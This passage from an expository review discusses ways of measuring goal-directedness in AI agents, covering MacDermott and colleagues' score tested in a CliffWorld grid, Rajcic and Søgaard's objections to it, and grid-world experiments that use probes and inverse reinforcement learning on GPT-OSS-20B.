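MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a score can't fall when the observer replaces a distant target with variables that carry all of the agent's influence on it. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world is therefore at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The observer needn't look far ahead to detect goal-directedness, but a high score for tomorrow's state is weak evidence of a long-term goal.

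### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and tries to reach the top-right corner without entering the cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored each policy against this reward, then used a small neural network to search for the best-scoring utility over states.

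One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored optimal policies. In the other, the agent took a random action a fixed share of the time and the optimal action otherwise.

| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Best score found for any utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
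| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, and the score for the true reward mostly falls. The second column stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. With the longest goal region, the best-scoring utility reaches 35.4, compared with 18.9 for the reward the agent was actually maximising. This is a problem for goal attribution because the measure favours the narrowest goal that fits the behaviour.

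In the first row, the best score over all utilities should be at least as high as the score for the environment's reward, but the network found only 34.3. MacDermott and colleagues say their search gives a lower bound because it may stop at a local optimum.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for an agent that still follows the optimal policy most of the time. The cliff is probably the reason, because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent acts randomly just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore have the goal in question and still score low because its errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

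The calculation also requires access to the environment, because a record of the agent's behaviour does not show what other policies would achieve.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In several of their examples, the agent can't affect the outcome, so these examples are useful for testing how the measure handles indifference.

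In the first example, the mouse is in a grid without cheese. All strategies are equally good at obtaining cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. The measure gives the opposite result, because a utility that the mouse can't affect always scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but a score of 0 means that the utility predicts them no better than chance. The example does show that the score can't detect that a mouse wants cheese if the mouse has no way to get it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness and say that a lack of evidence doesn't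 imply a lack of goals.

The second example replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the same theorem may cover it. The third replaces the cheese with a black hole, where the mouse ends up whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem applies here, because one could still model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. The theorem assumes that the causal diagram has no path from the mouse's choice to the outcome, but its proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here however one draws the diagram. The score is therefore 0 unless the observer adds another target, such as the direction of the mouse's first step.

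Their objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If all these goals predict the same moves in the grid, they get the same score. An observer could tell some of these goals apart by changing the grid, as Amin and Singh do, but would first have to think of the alternatives. The CliffWorld results show that the problem arises even in a simple environment.

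Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar objection and defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities. Most of the models it tests fall short by this definition. A mouse could score 0.19 because it is keen on cheese but sees poorly, or because it sees well but is only mildly interested in cheese. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test of what the mouse can see.

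In another example, two mice respond to each other's moves. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal diagram then contains loops, which the measure doesn't allow, and that solving it as a game quickly takes too much computation. Listing each step's moves separately would remove some of the loops, since a mouse can react only to moves that have already happened, but not those that arise when each mouse's strategy depends on what it expects the other's to be.

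Looking inside the agent may not avoid these problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse rewards, and they try to detect this property from a network's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this attempt. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't predict from the weights which task a network had learned. This is limited evidence, because weights are harder to compare between networks than activations, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the choice of classifier may have affected the result.

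Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. This is largely right, but a weaker objection to a measure that already follows Dennett. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that such measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Two observers who agree on the environment, the target and the permitted utilities will calculate the same score, and if their scores differ, they can see which choice caused the difference. Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

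### Language models in grid worlds

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned the goal themselves instead of searching for a utility. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, by showing it a grid as text and telling it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model reasoned and then chose one of four directions.

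The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six densities of walls from open floor to a maze. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated 10 grids and ran 10 attempts on each. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference over 300 pairs of grids.

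This method excludes the constant reward only because the experimenters chose the goal. Under a constant reward, every move would be correct. Unlike MEG, accuracy does not correct for chance. On open floor, two of the four directions usually lie on a shortest path, so a random agent would be right about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in a maze with a single route.

Adding keys and doors revealed preferences that the stated goal doesn't explain. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its incorrect moves were towards the key. In another test, where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Both routes are optimal, so the accuracy measure scores them equally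 and misses the model's preference for the one with the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model made mistakes because it represented the grid inaccurately. They reconstructed the model's map of the grid using probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The reconstructions labelled around 70% of squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many failures reflect a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

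That reading is plausible, and because the beliefs come from the probes, the observer can't invent them to suit each mistake. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would by chance be optimal on an equally inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). Replacing activations in a single layer also never changed the model's move in 456 trials, so the experiments don't show that the model acts on the map the probes recover.

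In a follow-up study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer the preferences instead of assuming them. They use the same language model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door, and fit a one-step version of maximum-entropy IRL to 3,194 decisions. The method assigns each state a value based on the model's activations and makes moves to higher-valued states more probable. With β fixed at 1, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

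Before reasoning, the inferred preferences are barely more informative than assigning every state the same value. Even after reasoning, they mispredict more than half of the moves. Some of the error may come from the method, which has to estimate values for unseen states. But Okcu and colleagues found the pattern substantially easier to recover when they fitted the same kind of model to an optimal planner's moves, so the weak fit probably also reflects irregularity in the language model's choices.
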